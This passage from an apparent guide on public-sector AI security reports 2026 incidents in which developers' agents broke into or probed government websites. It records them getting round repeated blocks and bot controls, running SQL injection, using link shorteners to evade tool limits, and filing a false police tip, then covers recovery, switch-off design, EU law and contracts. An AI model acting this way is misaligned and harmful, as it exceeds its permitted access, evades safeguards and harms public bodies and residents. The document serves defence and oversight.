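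Public bodies receive such notices as well as sending them. Several received them in 2026, after AI developers found that their own agents had entered or probed government systems. Most of the targets were ordinary websites rather than AI systems, but the incidents are a useful test of how quickly anyone notices an intrusion and passes on a warning.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The agent could not find the figure. It got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, where it ran commands, took internal files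 and left files of its own.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident the first known case of an AI hacking a government network (Egypt Independent, *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, 2026). The defence minister described the impact as "relatively minor". Albanese said that the agent had accessed no personal information and that there was no wider compromise of the agency (Jones, *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, 2026).

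Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline below from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
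| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
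| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew of the incident. The first 54 are easier to excuse, because the company had to search billions of runs. It then waited another 29 days so that it could give a complete account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

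Services Australia also lost time by leaving the email unread for nearly 36 hours and taking 12 days to ask for details, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Jones reported that the prime minister's office knew by 15 September, but the tabled documents, which are stronger evidence, support the later date. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In their response plans, public bodies should therefore decide who will speak to the public and agree the timing with the supplier.

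The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of September Stanciuc was reporting that the model had taken some. An agency that relied on the email would have had no urgent reason to change its passwords. Replacing credentials that might be safe takes a few hours' work, so it is better done before the investigation is complete.

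Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questioned whether the agent had needed to break in. Archived versions of the site's code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The files the agent wrote might have been charts, which the portal created whenever someone requested one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that the incident was a hack in the normal sense.

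OpenAI's email, which later became public, weakens the innocent explanation. The company wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions, then created a small test file and read it back. That goes beyond viewing a public page, though guest access may explain why the agent needed no password. When the doubts arose, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders had to rely on old copies of a website.

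### Other government sites

OpenAI's agents also accessed the sites of three other Australian public bodies. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, an agent found login details in a public crime map and used them to retrieve system settings and logs. In Victoria, agents found a key that the health department had left exposed and used it to download survey totals. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they got past controls meant to block automated visitors but apparently reached only public data. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September, about three months after the events. OpenAI told the institute last, even though the agent had tried its site before moving on to the Medicare portal.

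The incidents extended to North America. On 25 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, and had tried to hack a Department of Education site. A week later, Kovacs (2026) described attempts on the Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*. Researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI. The agents seem to have been looking for public data, but they used SQL injection, the database attack described earlier.

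Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar incidents in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, but this gives other agencies little help in checking for the same flaws.

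The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that had received a false tip from Claude. Claude had filled in a form on their website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (WPXI, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). A spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective had wasted time on it (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026).

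### How the intrusions came to light

In these incidents, agents doing tasks for their own developers, mostly ordinary searches for information, went further than anyone had intended. None of the incidents was a hostile state attack. A spy who entered the Medicare portal would have had more reason to hide and would not have emailed the agency afterwards.

The incidents still point to weak detection. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police both learned what had happened from the company whose model had done it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found signs that agents had probed the health institute's site by using public records on another website, without the institute's own logs. Albanese also said that the Medicare portal had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. If so, the portal's logs may have contained a run of failed requests,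 the kind of early sign that can trigger an alarm in a monitoring system.

But these were mostly public statistics sites, which agencies have less reason to watch than databases of claimants' files. Most of the known cases are also ones that developers and researchers chose to publish, and a case in which an agency quietly blocked an agent would probably not be among them. The incidents show that an intrusion can go unnoticed for weeks, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

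Philadelphia's spam filter prevented harm even though nobody had recognised the sender as an AI. Spam filters can hide genuine warnings as well as false tips, so a public body needs a separate address for security reports and someone on duty to read them. If Services Australia had checked its inbox every hour, it would have seen OpenAI's email about a day and a half sooner.

### Serving claimants and restarting the system

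While the agent is suspended, most claimants need their existing payments to continue. The benefits office can use its ordinary payment software, which doesn't depend on the agent, to pay the last amounts it verified. Caseworkers can then concentrate on new claims and emergencies, with a phone line and a counter for people who can't wait for a letter.

Clearing the backlog can take longer than the outage. At the earlier rate of 6,000 unanswered messages a day, a five-day suspension leaves a backlog of 30,000. If the restored system and the staff can together handle 12,000 messages a day, they can answer 2,000 old messages a day on top of the new ones and need 15 working days to catch up. Claimants could therefore notice the effects for four weeks from the start of the suspension.

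A second supplier's model could take over some of the work if the office has tested it in advance. But attacks often work on more than one model, so the thief's letters might work on the replacement too. Until staff understand the attack, the replacement should only draft replies and have no access to tools that change records.

Before restarting the original system, staff need to rebuild the server from clean copies, issue new keys, clear the agent's memory and remove any poisoned documents from the search index. They should also test the system on the thief's letter and variations of it. Passing these tests is only modest evidence that the system is safe, so the office should remove the agent's permission to change bank details.

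Staff also need to check the backlog before the agent reads any of it, because the thief may have sent more letters during the suspension. They can search for the same account number and similar wording. Staff could then limit the agent to drafting replies for its first week, and restore other permissions as caseworkers find that its drafts are sound.

If the office retires the system instead, it still has to protect the old server, which may contain claimants' data, logs and working keys. NCSC-IE advises securing a system that is nearing the end of its life as rigorously as one in use.

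### Water, power and the ability to switch AI off

Some public services can cause harm that can't be undone, such as a waterworks supplying unsafe water, so their protections have to work before the harm occurs. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published joint principles on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Three topics in the principles apply directly to incidents: fail-safe states, manual operation and the ability to switch AI off.

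A fail-safe state is the condition in which equipment does the least harm when something goes wrong. Suppose a town's waterworks uses AI to set the dose of chlorine. A simple controller, separate from the AI system, compares every proposed dose with fixed limits. If a dose falls outside them, or the AI stops responding, the controller uses a preset dose that engineers have judged safe. Switching equipment off is not always the safe choice, since cutting the power to a hospital could kill people. Fixed limits can't detect false sensor readings that lead the AI to choose a wrong dose that is still within them, so staff still need to test the water by hand.

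Manual operation requires enough staff as well as practice. If a town has ten pumping stations and four crews, and each crew needs two hours to reach a station and take it over, all ten will be under manual control after six hours. Reservoirs would need to hold at least six hours' supply to cover that delay. Keeping one person at every station around the clock, in three shifts, would then take 30 people a day. Many small utilities could not keep that up for long, so they also need simple automatic controls that work without AI.

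Suppliers increasingly build AI into equipment, so the ability to switch the AI off has to be part of the purchase. A utility needs a way to turn off a pump's AI features while keeping the pump running, and a contract that lets it do so without asking the supplier or losing technical support. The switch also needs protection, because an attacker might use it to turn off an AI system that helps staff find leaks. The utility can test these arrangements by running the plant without AI for a day when demand is low and every crew is available.

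## Legal duties and the capacity to meet them

A public body that uses AI must follow general laws on computer security and data protection as well as newer rules written for AI. In the European Union, the most detailed AI rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a benefits office's duty to protect its AI system comes mainly from the general laws, and much of the practical protection depends on its contracts.

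### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys a system is normally the deployer. The office can become the provider if it uses a general-purpose assistant for decisions that the Act treats as high-risk.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A tool that only sorts letters into queues may not be high-risk, but a system that proposes changes to payments is more likely to be.

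The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

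High-risk systems already on the market get more time to comply. If a supplier first sells one in November 2027, the supplier and the public authorities that use it have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. Later copies keep this extension as long as the design stays the same, so an office could install one in 2028 and still have until 2030. A system first sold in mid-December 2027 has to comply from the start. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release products early and leave the design unchanged, and an office that buys in 2028 should ask whether the system already meets the new requirements.

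Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers AI systems of every kind. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and anyone who runs AI systems for them, but they need not guarantee any particular level. An office could probably comply by running a sensible course, even if the course did not make its caseworkers harder to deceive.

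The other main articles on security apply only to high-risk systems. Their current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, overrule its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

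Neither article sets a minimum for how many bad actions these people must catch. In Yan's experiment, described earlier, people who could refuse any action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones. An office with a working stop button and a trained caseworker could therefore still be poorly protected.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use or output. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, but the provider must state in its instructions what level of security the system was tested for and what might reduce that level. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience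 Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the office has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the supervising authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One stolen benefit payment might not qualify, but sending a woman's new address to her former partner could, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

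Public authorities also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess how it could affect people's rights and decide what they would do if something went wrong.

### Reporting deadlines under NIS2

The *NIS 2 Directive* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022) sets cybersecurity rules that each EU member state has to write into national law. It covers central government bodies of any size, and regional bodies if a risk assessment shows that disruption of their services could seriously affect critical activities. Member states decide whether to include local bodies. Bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement are exempt.

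The bodies the directive covers must control access, train staff, keep backups, plan for incidents and manage risks from suppliers. These duties apply to all their computer systems, so they extend to an AI agent's account and keys even though the directive's list of measures does not mention AI.

They must also report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable harm to other people. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of confirming the incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage within 72 hours of confirming it, and a final report within a month of that notification. Reporting does not in itself increase their liability. The national response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and can give advice.

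The NIS2 deadlines run from when the office becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion after 83 days. If NIS2 had applied there, the agency would not have missed a deadline during that time, because it didn't know about the intrusion.

If an incident exposes personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually requires a separate report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. An office may therefore have to describe the same incident to several authorities while still trying to stop it. EU governments want to simplify reporting, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026. They favour one entry point for reports in each member state rather than one for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but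 raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun, so the present duties remain.

National laws that implement EU directives can arrive late. The Dutch law implementing NIS2 took effect on 15 August 2026 (Clyde & Co, *Dutch Cybersecurity Act enters into force on 15 August 2026*, 2026), almost two years after the directive's October 2024 deadline.

### Standards, and the rules in Britain and the United States

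The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. A European standard, EN 304 223, builds on it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The text of the standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. They include securing the supply chain, monitoring the system's behaviour, and documenting data, models and prompts. The standard names indirect prompt injection as a risk, while Article 15 of the AI Act covers it only in general terms.

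National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. This deadline does not oblige a council or its supplier to follow the standard. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for it. A public body can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and ETSI has a companion document on how to check compliance.

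Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create binding duties, mostly for companies that serve other organisations. It would extend regulation to data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT (Shelby, 2026). Penalties would reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a brief notification within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72. Technology providers could also have to tell customers about significant incidents, which would help councils that now rely on suppliers to volunteer this information.

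The bill was still going through Parliament in late November 2026 (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). In October, the government had tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, but left the details to later legislation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A House of Lords committee thought the bill fell short and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

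In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for both logging and AI. In April 2025 it told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and stop using any system that falls short. High-impact AI includes many systems that affect access to benefits. OMB's rules do not bind states or cities.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In August 2025 it also proposed sets of security controls for AI, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. These sets adapt a catalogue of controls that federal agencies already use, so they should be easier to adopt than a new standard.

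| Rule | Who has to follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (literacy) | Providers and deployers in the EU | Binding |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (oversight, accuracy and security) | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems of an older, unchanged design |
| AI Act, Article 26 (monitoring and logs) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
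| NIS2 | Central government, some regional bodies, and local bodies if the state chooses | Binding through national law |
| British bill | Mainly suppliers of essential and IT services | Still in Parliament in late November |
| OMB's rules | US federal agencies | Binding |
| EN 304 223, the British code and NIST's framework | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Voluntary |

### Shortages of staff, money and modern systems

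Many public bodies lack the staff to carry out these duties, and some may have nobody to read the logs that the law requires them to keep. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. American agencies cited a lack of staff as one reason for missing their logging deadline.

Old systems make the problem worse. The same British audit counted at least 228 ageing IT systems in government departments, and found significant gaps in the protection of 58 critical systems that independent reviewers had assessed. An old case database may let an account open every file or none, so an office can't limit its agent to one case at a time. If other software can't connect to the database directly, the agent may have to operate it through the screen, where attacks have succeeded more often. Replacing the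 database could improve security more than buying another detector, but it could take years.

Annual budgets also suit AI poorly. A supplier may replace a model in June, months after a council has set its testing budget. The council then has to take money from something else, postpone the update or use an untested model.

In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) list ten reasons why public bodies fail to manage such risks. They searched four academic databases, added official guidance and looked for recurring causes. They kept only causes that were supported by documents, specific to AI and traceable to a particular part of an institution.

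One cause is "speed asymmetry", meaning that an employee can start using a new tool in minutes, while a rule about it takes months or years. Another is a "governance vacuum". The IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have defined responsibilities, but none of these covers a caseworker's use of a chatbot, so no department is accountable for a leak. The remaining causes include missing procurement rules, overloaded security teams, alert fatigue and dependence on suppliers.

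The researchers then compared the ten causes with the text of five widely used frameworks for managing security or AI, including two from NIST. They rated each framework's coverage of each cause as full, partial or none. Only six of the 50 ratings were full, and 21 were none. No framework dealt with unapproved use or alert fatigue.

Salahuddin and colleagues based the list on published documents and their own judgement. They did not interview officials or study incidents, so they can't show how common each cause is or which does the most harm. Some of their ratings are also doubtful. They give NIST's AI framework full marks on explaining decisions because of its "Explain function", but their own description lists only four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They also conclude that no framework addresses the governance vacuum, although their table gives all five partial credit for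 it.

Whatever rating the frameworks deserve, the list is still useful as a set of questions for finding gaps. A council might find, for example, that it cannot name the person responsible for a leak through an unapproved chatbot.

### What a contract can secure

A contract can fill some of the gaps in the law. For example, Article 26 requires an office to keep logs only if they are under its control. If the supplier holds all the logs, the office may comply with the article and still have none to examine after a theft.

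| Subject | What the office could require | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Daily copies of inputs, outputs and tool calls, in a form staff can search | An investigation that has to wait for the supplier |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version available during tests, and a faster procedure for urgent fixes | Reliance on tests of a model that is no longer in use |
| Incidents | A first notice within 24 hours, sent to an address that somebody watches, even if the facts are incomplete | Weeks in which the office doesn't know that it should change its passwords |
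| Outside testing | Permission to hire testers to attack a copy that contains invented claimants | Dependence on the supplier's own choice of tests |
| Exit | Return of data, logs and settings, deletion of the supplier's copies, and six months of service during a handover | A choice between a bad supplier and no service |

The terms also have to cover the supplier's own suppliers. A council may buy its assistant from a local software company that rents the model from a large developer. The software company can't give 30 days' notice of a change if the developer gives it none. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require the provider and the companies that supply its models and other components to agree in writing what information and technical access those companies must give. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

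If a council adapts an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, the council becomes the provider. The amended Act then requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The Act exempts suppliers that have clearly specified that their system must not become high-risk. The council should look for such a statement before signing, because it could leave the council with all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

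Even a good contract has limits. A supplier that takes two months to find an intrusion can't report it within 24 hours, and a six-month handover period would not have helped American agencies that were ordered to stop using Claude. Compensation may arrive long after a claimant has lost her home. The council also needs someone to read the supplier's notices, run the tests and insist on the terms.

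### A ministry and a small municipality

Suppose a national ministry and a town of 8,000 people, both in the EU, use the same AI system to process benefits letters. NIS2 covers the ministry, but it covers the town only if the member state has chosen to include local bodies. If the system is high-risk, the AI Act gives both the same main duties. The Act lets small companies use simplified technical documents but offers small councils no similar relief. It only requires the European Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local authorities when it writes guidelines.

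Much of the work is the same whatever the size of the office. If testing updates, checking logs and managing the contract take 400 hours a year, the work takes about 0.6 seconds per message at the ministry, assuming it handles 2.5 million messages a year. At the town, assuming 12,500 messages, it takes almost two minutes per message, which might be more than the AI system saves.

Emergencies are harder still for the town, because one technician working 37.5 hours a week covers only 22% of its 168 hours. If a caseworker discovers a theft at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 24-hour deadline expires on Saturday afternoon, when the technician may be away. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people, or about six with cover for holidays and sickness.

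The ministry also has more bargaining power. A supplier may change its contract to win a national customer, but is likely to offer the town its standard terms. The town could get better terms by joining a contract that the ministry or a group of councils has negotiated.

The ministry's size also creates problems, because it probably has more old systems, more suppliers and more people who must agree before anyone switches an agent off. In the town hall, a caseworker who sees a strange draft can walk down the corridor and tell the technician. The town may also need less protection, because it can do without an agent. At 50 messages a day, two caseworkers could write all the replies themselves and use a language model only to suggest wording.

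### Central services and local control

Apart from the shared testing described earlier, the main argument for a central service is that small councils can't meet round-the-clock duties alone. If 12 towns share a duty team of six, each pays for half a post. The team can also negotiate one contract and use what it learns from an attack on one town to protect the other 11.

The case for local control rests partly on what local staff know. A caseworker in the town may know that a landlord has just raised every rent in one street, so she can tell that ten similar letters are genuine. An analyst 200 miles away might mistake them for an attack. Local staff also know which claimants can't wait if the system stops.

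Salahuddin and colleagues point out that people can't opt out of a benefits decision that an AI system has processed, and that appeals procedures designed for human decisions may not let them challenge it properly. A claimant is more likely to get an answer from a town official who can correct her record than from a remote team that only runs the software. Under the AI Act, a town that uses a system under its own authority remains a deployer, so it keeps its duties even if it buys a central service.

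These arguments support dividing the work. The central team is better placed to test models, watch for attacks, negotiate with suppliers and answer calls at night. The town should keep making the decisions about its claimants, including whether to approve changes to their payments. Both need the power to suspend the agent, because the central team may see an attack on several towns before any town does, while a caseworker may notice a false draft that raised no alarm.

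Shared work can also make it unclear who should report an incident. If the central team detects a theft on Friday evening, it may assume that the town will report it, while the town assumes that the central team has already done so. Their agreement should name the person who sends the first report and a deputy.
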